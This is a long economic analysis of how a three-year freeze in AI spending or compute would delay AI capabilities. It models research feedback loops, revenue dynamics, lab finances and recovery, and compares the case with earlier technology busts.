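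Between these extremes, the exact value of ρ would make little difference at first. Suppose training compute and algorithms have each multiplied effective compute by 3 a year. To keep its old pace, a lab with flat compute would have to double its rate of algorithmic progress, from 3x to 9x a year. By the formula, that takes 4 times as much labor if ρ is 0, and 5.2 times as much if ρ is −0.4.

The difference would appear later, as ideas got harder to find. With the earlier middle value of β, 0.46, the lab would have to raise its research effort about 2.7x every year to keep up that pace. If its maximum speed were 6x, it would reach that limit in about a year. If the maximum were 32x, it would take a little under three years. AI labor could therefore hide almost all the effects of a short freeze but still fail to prevent a large delay from a long one.

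### How strong the feedback loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues asked how much better AI would have to make research for progress to keep accelerating with human staff and compute held constant. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which then help find better algorithms. Setting aside the revenue that more capable models bring in, the acceleration sustains itself if:

*return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1*

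They estimate the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about 3x a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and put the third term at about 6.5, equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold rise in training compute. The middle term must then be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. For scale, one point separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from Claude Opus 4.8.

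The actual figure seems to be lower than 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, when AI had no clearly measurable effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, while 15% a point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and it covers engineering rather than research as a whole, so the figure for research is probably below 9% a point.

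But the threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve 10x a year, as Anson Ho guessed, while research effort still grows 3x a year, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate.

A loop too weak to sustain acceleration would still soften a freeze. At 9% a point, the three terms multiply to about 0.6, which means that better AI makes up for about 60% of the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The rate of algorithmic progress would then take 2.4 times as long to halve. For a three-year freeze on both compute and hiring, starting from progress of 3x a year, the ideas-production equation gives:

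| β | Efficiency gain without AI labor | Efficiency gain at 9% a point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3x | 8x |
| 0.46 | 7.5x | 13x |
| 0.30 | 9.8x | 16x |

Without any slowdown, the gain would be 27x. At these settings, AI labor recovers roughly a third to a half of the lost algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale, but none of the lost growth in training compute.

The right-hand column may be too optimistic, because AI's contribution to research has grown partly through heavier use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A lab with flat compute could not repeat that increase for long without giving up experiments, so a freeze would remove some of the 9%.

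However, 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably risen. In one test of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better than human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. METR's October assessment of Anthropic also found more acceleration than an average over the earlier period would suggest. But Anthropic's compute was growing rapidly at the time, so the assessment can't show how much of the acceleration would continue without new chips.

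## Does AI revenue cushion a fall in investment or deepen it?

The forecasts discussed so far assume a fall in spending, but its size and length depend partly on AI revenue. Revenue can cushion the fall because customers keep paying after investors stop. It can also deepen the fall if labs with less compute build weaker models, earn less from them and then buy even less compute.

### The loop in three lines

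A simple model of a lab's finances needs three equations:

*investment = reinvested revenue + outside funding*

*revenue = constant × capability^a*

*capability = constant × effective compute^b*

Revenue helps fund investment, which buys compute, which in turn affects revenue. When effective compute changes by 1%, revenue changes by a × b percent. Shareholders and lenders, who provide outside funding, also watch revenue.

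Suppose a lab has 1% less compute than its trend, and its revenue eventually falls *m*% below trend as a result. Suppose also that outside funding falls *c*% for each 1% of lost revenue. The percentage missing from the lab's next budget is then:

*strength of the loop = m × (revenue's share of the budget + c × outside funding's share)*

After a shock ends, the shortfall in compute fades if the loop's strength is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. The table shows a lab whose compute normally grows 2.5x a year, so 60% of its chips are less than a year old. A temporary funding shock leaves its compute 20% below trend, and from then on only the loop affects its budget.

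| Strength of the loop | Shortfall at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 14% | 10% | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 25% | 31% | 38% |

Even in the last row, the lab's compute grows about 2.3x a year instead of 2.5x. A feedback loop that amplifies a shock can take years to do serious damage, because the lab keeps its old chips and its customers.

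### How strong the loop might be

Comparing growth rates gives a rough value for *m*. OpenAI's revenue nearly tripled in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If effective compute grew 15x (the round figure used earlier) in that time, each 1% increase in effective compute brought about 0.4% more revenue (log 3 ÷ log 15). A lab with less compute also runs fewer experiments, which roughly doubles the long-run effect, to 0.8%.

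*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew much faster, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion. The two labs' combined revenue grew five- to sixfold, which puts *m* at about 0.6 at first and 1.2 in the long run.

The next table gives the strength of the loop for a lab that gets half its budget from revenue, as OpenAI roughly does.

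| Revenue lost per 1% less compute (*m*) | Outside funding doesn't react (*c* = 0) | Falls in proportion to revenue (*c* = 1) | Falls three times as much (*c* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 1.2% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The shock fades in all three rows if investors ignore the dip in revenue, but it grows in two of them if investors overreact.

These values of *m* are probably too high for an industry-wide bust. They rest on the assumption that better models caused all revenue growth, though labs also gained customers by hiring sales staff and launching products. A lab that falls behind alone also loses customers to its rivals, but if every lab slows down together, customers have no better model to switch to. On the other hand, a lab that has sold all its capacity loses revenue when it has fewer chips, even if its models are as good as before.

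Revenue can also stall while capability improves. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). AI time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months at the time.

### Adding the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues combine this loop with the one in which AI speeds up AI research. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without outside help if three terms add up to more than 1:

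*AI research loop + revenue loop through training compute and data + revenue loop through research compute > 1*

Research compute here covers experiments and running AI researchers. The model applies to a whole economy or a single company and assumes that investment rises in proportion to revenue. The same sum determines whether a shortfall fades or grows, because a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate growth also makes a shortfall larger over time.

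Cunningham and colleagues didn't estimate the revenue terms, but the figures above allow a rough calculation. The AI research loop came to about 0.6 in the earlier estimate. At OpenAI's rate, the revenue loop through training compute adds 0.4, which brings the sum to about 1 without the third term. The two loops could therefore amplify a shock together, even though each is too weak to do so alone. However, both inputs are more likely too high than too low, so the true sum could easily be below 1.

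The most important missing number is *c*. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs' budgets depend mostly on what investors expect, not on current revenue, and they ask for credible estimates of how the cost of raising money responds to changes in capability. Without those estimates, we can't tell which column of the table above applies.

### What the labs' own revenue could pay for

OpenAI still depends heavily on investors, while Anthropic roughly pays its own way:

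| Lab and period | Revenue | Operating costs | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $34 billion | 38% |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $16.8 billion | 40% |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $20.9 billion | 48% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $10.6 billion | 109% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $17.5 billion | 97% |

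The 2025 figures come from *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors), which relies on press reports of OpenAI's audited accounts. OpenAI's 2026 costs are the sum of its revenue and adjusted operating loss, as given in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The comparison between the labs is approximate because Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Anthropic's costs also include stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without such items, its third-quarter profit was 15% of revenue.

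If outside funding stopped, OpenAI would have to cut its costs quickly. At $50 billion a year, its revenue comes to $12.5 billion a quarter, which is $8.4 billion less than it spent in the third quarter. It could close the gap by cutting all costs by 40%. If it cut only compute, and compute makes up the same share of its costs as at Anthropic, it would have to cut compute spending by about 70%. Other companies could rent the chips it no longer used, so the world's installed compute would not fall by that much.

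Without new investors, Anthropic could maintain its current spending even if its revenue stopped growing, but it could increase spending only if revenue grew. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If revenue kept growing 47% a quarter, it would rise 4.7x in a year, enough to pay for the 4x annual growth in Anthropic's compute spending.

Anthropic also has less freedom to cut spending than its accounts suggest. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, up from the $518 billion reported in September (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts the amount due within 12 months at $70 billion, about a year of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate. At the end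 of September, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, more than twice the amount due.

Some of Anthropic's compute would be easier to drop because it is under short-term contracts. The company's third-quarter operating loss came mainly from $5 billion of this compute (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which made up about half of its compute spending that quarter. Short-term compute costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts, so letting the short-term contracts expire would cut compute spending by about half but reduce the number of chips by less than that.

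The large cloud companies can draw on their other businesses, but Epoch AI projects that the five largest now spend all of their operating cash flow on capital projects. Without borrowing or selling new shares, they could keep spending at about the 2026 level but could not raise it much. They already want more money than their operations bring in. Google, for example, planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

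If all outside funding stopped but customers stayed, total AI spending would be closer to the flat-spending scenario than to the flat-compute scenario. The neoclouds, which buy chips with borrowed money, would have to cut spending much more. The cloud companies would also lose some income from AI labs that could no longer pay for the compute they rent.

### Share prices can fall further than spending

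Todd argued that share prices could crash without AI investment falling much, because the large cloud companies' revenue doesn't vary much with the business cycle. He was replying to a reader of his essay who argued that AI depends so heavily on exponential growth in money and staff that a bust would slow it much more than the dot-com crash slowed its underlying technology. Todd agreed that this would happen if investment in compute fell a lot and stayed low.

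Todd added that this had seemed more plausible when he wrote the essay. Debt now pays for more of the compute, and the cloud companies spend far more on data centers relative to their revenue. He also argued that new advances might bring investors back during the lag before a cut takes effect. This persuaded the reader that a strong downward loop between investment and capability was less likely.

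A crash could hurt OpenAI without bankrupting it. Its latest funding round values the company at $1.25 trillion, and the first $11 billion raised covers one quarter's losses. At that valuation, OpenAI could cover a year of losses, about $44 billion, by selling 3.5% of the company. If its valuation fell 80%, it would have to sell 17%. Existing shareholders would hate that, but some might prefer it to closing data centers. OpenAI would be in much more trouble if investors refused to buy at any price. It has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, so it could not sell shares on the stock market before then.

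### Would cheaper AI raise or lower spending on compute?

Algorithms would keep improving for a while during a freeze, so each task would take less compute and AI would get cheaper. The effect on revenue depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose the price halves. If each 1% drop in price raises use by 1.5%, use rises 2.8x and revenue 1.4x. If each 1% drop raises use by only 0.5%, use rises 1.4x and revenue falls by 30%. Spending on compute would probably rise or fall with revenue.

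After DeepSeek's efficient models succeeded in early 2025, many commentators predicted lower demand for chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded by citing the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase total consumption. An essay from Epoch AI supports Nadella's conclusion but not the analogy. Most studies of modern energy markets find that efficiency reduces total use, and better fuel economy in cars mostly saves money. More efficient use of water, by contrast, has often raised consumption.

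The history of computers supports both sides. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of computing fell by a factor of more than a trillion. Spending on computers still rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US GDP in 2000. That share declined after the dot-com crash, even though computers kept getting cheaper. The essay suggests that the market had become saturated, since a second phone adds little for someone who already has one.

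The essay expects AI spending to keep rising because better algorithms make large training runs more worthwhile and because cheaper AI can replace more human labor. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. Efficiency gains therefore don't always reduce spending, though investors might have raised their budgets without them. The essay accepts that spending would fall if AI stopped improving at roughly the level of early-2025 chatbots.

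Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that customers spend more in total when AI prices fall. Dina cites Bloomberg's view that aggressive price cuts, along with new models and AI agents, helped OpenAI raise its revenue by almost 50% in one quarter. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters, but its revenue still grew by $5.4 billion. Both labs also released better models, so these results don't show how customers would respond to lower prices alone. During a freeze, better models would arrive more slowly, and a price war could then reduce revenue.

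### Why *GATE* can't model a credit shock

*GATE* includes an investment loop for the whole world economy. Investment pays for compute, compute automates work, automated work raises output, and higher output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner decides how to divide that output:

*consumption + AI hardware + hardware research + software research + other capital = world output*

The planner chooses the division that maximizes the total value of consumption over time, with later consumption counting for less. It has to keep buying chips to maintain its compute, because *GATE* assumes that wear and obsolescence remove 30% of the stock each year.

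Adjustment costs, the price penalty for expanding quickly, keep the planner from buying everything at once. They would also soften the effect of a spending cut, because each unit of compute would cost less when a company expanded more slowly. In the earlier example of a company that bought 150% of its installed compute in a year, halving the budget would reduce the compute bought by only about a third.

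But the best level of investment in *GATE* is far above what anyone invests. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that it would have been $25 trillion for 2025, about a quarter of world output and 37 times what UBS expected the large cloud companies to spend in 2026. The figure is so high because AI that automated all work would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays workers, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner would justify an enormous investment.

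Potlogea and Ho tried to make the figure more realistic with two optional settings. One makes investment in research seem only a tenth as productive, because a company that makes a discovery can't capture all of its benefits. This barely changed the result. The other makes the planner uncertain how much work AI can automate, with a 50% chance that AI never automates more than 30% of tasks. With both settings on, investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still roughly $16 trillion.

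The paper suggests other explanations for the gap, including fear of regulation and the cost of robots, but can't determine which matters most. It still treats the result as some evidence that companies invest too little in AI. A more cautious conclusion is that the model is a poor guide to how much further investment would fall if lenders withdrew, because it can't explain why investment is already so low.

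The planner in *GATE* also controls all of the world's output, never borrows and can't go bankrupt. The model therefore can't represent a credit shock, in which companies that can't borrow cancel projects they still consider worthwhile.

In comments for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub recommended adding taxes and subsidies on investment, which could greatly change *GATE*'s timelines. A temporary tax on AI investment would crudely imitate a credit shock. Golub also called some of the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial. He pointed out that companies competing for a monopoly might invest more than a planner would, which makes the gap between *GATE* and reality even harder to explain.

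In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, Ryan Greenblatt praised *GATE* for modeling how money earned from automation funds new chip factories. But he called some of its assumptions fatal because they effectively ignore AI that works faster or better than people. He also objected that *GATE* doesn't set aside compute for experiments. A budget cut in the model can reduce spending on software research, but the model can't show what happens when researchers have money but no chips.

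### A bust as cause and as evidence

*GATE*'s uncertainty setting can represent another kind of bust, in which the planner cuts investment after learning that AI can automate less work than it had expected. The cut delays AI, but this limit on automation would have delayed it even if investment had continued.

Real busts can combine the two. An example with invented numbers shows how to separate them. A forecaster thinks that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and that a bust is more likely if progress is slow:

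| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Years to the milestone without a bust | 2 | 8 |
| Chance of a bust | 10% | 40% |
| Delay caused by a bust | 1 year | 4 years |

Without a bust, the forecaster expects a five-year wait. If a bust happens, the forecaster considers slow progress four times as likely as fast progress, and the expected wait rises to 10.2 years (20% × 3 + 80% × 12). The bust causes an average of 3.4 years of that 5.2-year increase. The other 1.8 years come from the forecaster now thinking slow progress is more likely. A government that rescued the AI companies could prevent at most the 3.4-year delay.

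How much a forecaster should learn from a bust depends on its cause. A rise in interest rates could cause a bust whether AI was progressing quickly or slowly, so the forecaster would still consider fast and slow progress equally likely and would move the date by only 2.5 years, the average of the two delays. If customers canceled their contracts because AI agents kept failing at real work, the bust would be much stronger evidence of slow progress.

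Revenue can disappoint for reasons other than weak AI. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was running nearly 20% below its own projections in November. Price cuts or competition from Anthropic could explain that shortfall even if OpenAI's models were improving as fast as planned. If investors left for that reason, the loss of funding would delay AI, but their departure would be stronger evidence about profits than about capability. Forecasters can also measure capability directly, so a bust should change their view of capability less than their view of earnings.

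Whitfill and colleagues and the AI Futures Project change only compute growth in their models, so the delays they calculate include only the effect of less compute. A forecaster who moves a date back by five years after a crash may be reporting a different quantity, even if it is also described as the effect of the bust.

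## What would a three-year freeze cost, and would the time be made up?

If AI spending stayed flat for three years, AI capabilities would be roughly 8 to 17 months behind, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on growing compute. If installed compute stayed flat instead, the delay would be 16 to 36 months. These figures come from an illustrative calculation with round numbers, not a forecast.

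### The calculation

Suppose that before the freeze, AI spending doubles every year and price-performance improves 1.4x a year, the rate in *Slowdown After 2028*, so installed compute grows 2.8x a year. Algorithmic efficiency grows 3.5x a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimated, so effective compute grows 9.8x a year. Labs always divide their compute in the same proportions, and no chips wear out. When the freeze ends after three years, effective compute starts growing 9.8x a year again.

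With the same growth rates as in the earlier example, installed compute grows 4.9x in three years if spending stays flat and 22x without a freeze. The freeze therefore leaves installed compute 4.5 times smaller than it would have been (22 ÷ 4.9).

Algorithms would normally become 43 times as efficient in that time (3.5³). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that capability gains would rely more heavily on algorithms if investment fell, so it matters a great deal whether their progress would continue:

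- If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute growth, labs lose none of it.
- If all of it depends on compute growth, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, it slows by the same proportion. Growth of 4.9x instead of 22x is 52% of normal on a logarithmic scale, so algorithms improve only 7x (43^0.52) and end up 6.2 times less efficient than on trend.
- If half of it depends on compute growth, algorithms improve at 76% of their normal rate. They improve 17x and end up 2.5 times less efficient.

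Multiplying the shortfalls in compute and algorithms gives the total shortfall in effective compute, which the formula for a one-time shortfall converts into a delay:

*delay in years = ln(total shortfall) ÷ ln(9.8)*

| Scenario | Progress that depends on compute growth | Compute shortfall | Algorithmic shortfall | Total shortfall | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending | None | 4.5x | none | 4.5x | 8 months |
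| Flat spending | Half | 4.5x | 2.5x | 11x | 13 months |
| Flat spending | All | 4.5x | 6.2x | 27x | 17 months |
| Flat compute | None | 22x | none | 22x | 16 months |
| Flat compute | Half | 22x | 6.5x | 144x | 26 months |
| Flat compute | All | 22x | 43x | 941x | 36 months |

In the last row nothing improves for three years, so the delay is exactly three years. If companies bought no chips and 9% of their existing ones failed each year, the delay would be 18 to 39 months. The delay can exceed three years because labs would finish the freeze with fewer chips than they had at the start. The AI Futures Project's simulation of a freeze in 2027 gave a delay of nine years because compute never started growing again.

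The ideas-production equation suggests which rows are most plausible. For a three-year freeze on compute and hiring, it implies an algorithmic shortfall of about 3x to 6x. With flat compute, that shortfall implies a delay of 21 to 26 months, close to the row in which half of algorithmic progress depends on compute growth.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one input of the flat-spending scenario. The delays are in months, measured at the end of the freeze.

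| Change | No dependence | Half | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 13 | 17 |
| The freeze lasts one year | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| The freeze lasts five years | 15 | 23 | 32 |
| Spending normally grows 1.5x a year | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Spending normally grows 3x a year | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Algorithms normally improve 10x a year | 5 | 11 | 17 |
| Price-performance grows 1.2x a year during the freeze | 9 | 15 | 20 |
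| Algorithmic progress slows two years late | 8 | 9 | 10 |

A shorter freeze causes less delay in proportion to its length. In the middle column, the first year of flat spending adds about three months of delay, the second four and the third five. Each further year adds a little more than the one before, up to a limit of almost six months per year. The first year adds the least because spending held at its end-of-boom level still raises installed compute 1.9x, while later years raise it proportionally less. If compute is held flat instead, every year of the freeze adds the same delay unless algorithmic progress slows with a lag.

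If chip prices fall by a factor of 1.2 a year instead of 1.4, the delay grows by only one to three months. A fixed budget then buys 37% less compute in the third year, but labs still have all the chips from the boom and the early part of the freeze.

The lag row assumes a two-year lag, the low end of the guess in the comments on Nesov's essay. With this lag, the freeze causes little delay while it lasts, but the delay keeps growing for two years after spending recovers because algorithms are still responding to the missing compute. By then the delay has reached the 13 or 17 months in the first row. A milestone that labs would have reached during the freeze might slip only slightly, while one from a few years later would slip by the full amount.

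The choice of baseline can matter more than anything in the table. Every row compares the freeze with a continued boom. If spending would otherwise have followed UBS's forecast for the hyperscalers, growing 25% and then 6%, with another 6% in the third year, keeping it flat would cause a delay of only two to six months, because most of the slowdown would already be in the baseline.

### What would it take for growth to resume?

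Normal growth could return after three years only with a very large increase in spending. If spending stayed flat for another year after the flat-spending freeze, installed compute would grow only 1.5x that year. For it to grow 2.8x, companies would have to spend 3.6 times as much as the year before.

Suppose instead that spending goes back to doubling every year, which seems a more natural meaning of "the boom resumes". Companies have still missed three doublings, so in the long run they buy an eighth of the compute they would have bought. The shortfall in installed compute grows from 4.5x at the end of the freeze to 6.2x a year later and eventually to 8x. The low, middle and high estimates of the delay also grow, from 8, 13 and 17 months to 11, 18 and 24.

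Making up all the lost compute within a year would take 23 times the previous year's spending. If UBS's 2026 forecast of $673 billion is the base, the hyperscalers would have to spend more than $15 trillion. A partial recovery seems much more plausible than a return to the old trend.

Recovery from a flat-compute freeze would be cheaper at first because chips would have kept improving. Companies would have cut chip spending by about nine tenths during the freeze. If they returned to their old budget in the fourth year, they would buy 3.8 times as much compute as before the freeze and multiply the installed total by 3.5. If spending then doubled every year, labs would eventually recover two to four months of the delay.

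Even this small rebound depends on chips continuing to improve 1.4x a year while hardly anyone buys them. If the rate fell to 1.3x, the rebound would disappear, because the old budget would raise installed compute only 2.8x in the fourth year, which is normal growth.

### Reasons to expect a rebound

The idea of a rebound is more familiar from debates about pausing AI research by law. During such a pause, companies might keep buying chips, and researchers could use them all once the pause ended. AI safety researchers call this a hardware overhang. In the scenario Gan uses, a lab that stopped capability research for a year would restart with four times as much compute and do research twice as fast. By Gan's equations, it would finish the 18-month period about five months late instead of twelve. An investment freeze creates much less of an overhang, because the lack of chips causes the delay.

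Developers would, however, accumulate half-finished buildings, permits and power connections during the freeze. Filling a finished hall with chips is much faster than building a new site, so the first new compute could arrive quickly after it ended.

Researchers would also have ideas that they had lacked the compute to test. In the ideas-production equation, algorithms that have fallen behind improve faster once experiment compute returns, because the easier discoveries have not yet been made. In the middle case, algorithms end up 2.5 times less efficient than on trend. If experiment compute then went straight back to its trend and β were 0.46, algorithmic efficiency would at first grow 6.7x a year instead of 3.5x. Returning to trend that quickly would require the enormous jump in spending described above, so a real rebound would be weaker.

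Demand for AI chips has previously jumped after a flat year. Nvidia's revenue didn't grow in the year to January 2023, but it more than doubled the next year, to $61 billion, after ChatGPT's success. But AI chips made up a much smaller share of the world's chip production then, so suppliers would find it harder to repeat that growth from 2026 levels.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviews several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event paused progress and rapid catch-up growth followed. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of World War II and didn't properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose very fast for two years but did not quite return to the earlier trend.

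The comparison is unfavorable for AI because a freeze would slow the development of AI chips, whose main buyers are AI companies. Jet engines, by contrast, kept improving while the record stood still, since racing cars are a negligible part of their market. However, the search is limited evidence because the researcher didn't count how many of the technologies had paused for an outside reason.

### Reasons the loss could last

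Suppliers are the most obvious obstacle to a quick recovery. They would have little reason to expand during a freeze, and when it ended they would receive several times as many orders but need years to build new factories.

Memory buyers can wait years for enough supply even when they have plenty of money. Samsung and SK Hynix are investing more but expect shortages to persist, because complex manufacturing limits how quickly new capacity can start up (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*). The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory company, sees little chance of supply matching demand before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*).

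Memory makers also risk building too much. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July 2026 investors were already worried the expansion could end in oversupply. A freeze beginning in January 2027 would make a glut more likely, because factories ordered during the shortage would open while their customers' budgets were flat. Memory would get cheaper, which would help labs during the freeze. But memory makers would probably respond by cutting investment, as SK hynix did in 2023, and buyers could face another shortage when their budgets grew again.

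AI Impacts suggests that venture capital could come back soon after a pause, but that people who had moved to other fields would take longer to recruit again. Students choosing a career during a long freeze might avoid AI. A three-year freeze with flat budgets might not drive many people away, since labs could still pay their existing staff, but a collapse in funding would be much more damaging.

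### How long did earlier busts last?

Investment took more than a decade to recover from several earlier technology busts:

| Measure | Peak | Back at its peak |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by US broadband providers | 2000 | not by 2024 |
| Worldwide sales of chip-making equipment | 2000 | 2017 |
| Attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | early 2010s |

These recoveries are returns to the old peak. Returning to the old trend would have taken longer. The first two rows are not adjusted for inflation, which makes those recoveries look better than they were.

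The telecom bust has the best data. The *2023 Broadband Capex Report* (2024) from USTelecom, the industry's trade association, gives yearly figures back to 1996. Spending grew 21% a year from 1996 to 2000, reaching $118.1 billion, then fell to $57.0 billion in 2003, about a quarter of what it would have been if the earlier growth had continued. Spending didn't pass its 1998 level again until 2013. The highest total since the bust was $102.4 billion in 2022, and USTelecom's *2024 Broadband Capex Report* (2025) puts spending in 2024 at $89.6 billion.

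Sales of chip-making equipment recovered sooner but still took 17 years. SEMI (2017), the equipment makers' trade association, reported that 2017 would be the first year to beat the record of $47.7 billion set in 2000. Yet chip density kept growing at its old pace until at least 2014, even though chip makers were spending less on equipment than in 2000. A long slump in investment therefore doesn't have to slow technical progress for as long.

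The 1980s boom in AI research is easier to measure than the bust. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) shows US federal funding rising from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, where its yearly figures end. *Between the Booms*, in *Communications of the ACM*, instead uses conference attendance, which fell from 1986 until about 1999. Grants became harder to get, leaving fewer opportunities for graduate students and young researchers.

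Disappointment with the technology contributed to that slump, along with a lack of money. Companies had bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and found them expensive to maintain. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* reports that by 1989 the computer maker DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its own systems. Investors left partly because of this disappointment, so a purely financial shock would not last as long as the 25 years that attendance took to recover.

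Research also continued under other names, and some of it benefited from computers that customers outside AI were paying for. In 1984, IBM's speech recognition system needed a mainframe overnight to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary personal computers could transcribe continuous speech. An AI bust today would leave fewer such customers for the memory and packaging that AI chips need.

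None of these cases matches a three-year freeze followed by a full recovery. Telecom companies cut spending by half, and their industry never returned to its earlier growth. In the illustration, if AI spending followed the same percentages after its peak as US broadband spending did after 2000, and half of algorithmic progress depended on compute growth, capabilities would be 16 months behind after three years and 28 months behind after five. The three-year delay is only three months longer than with flat spending, because even a shrinking budget would buy better chips and add them to those bought during the boom. Most of the damage would come later, in the years when spending failed to recover.
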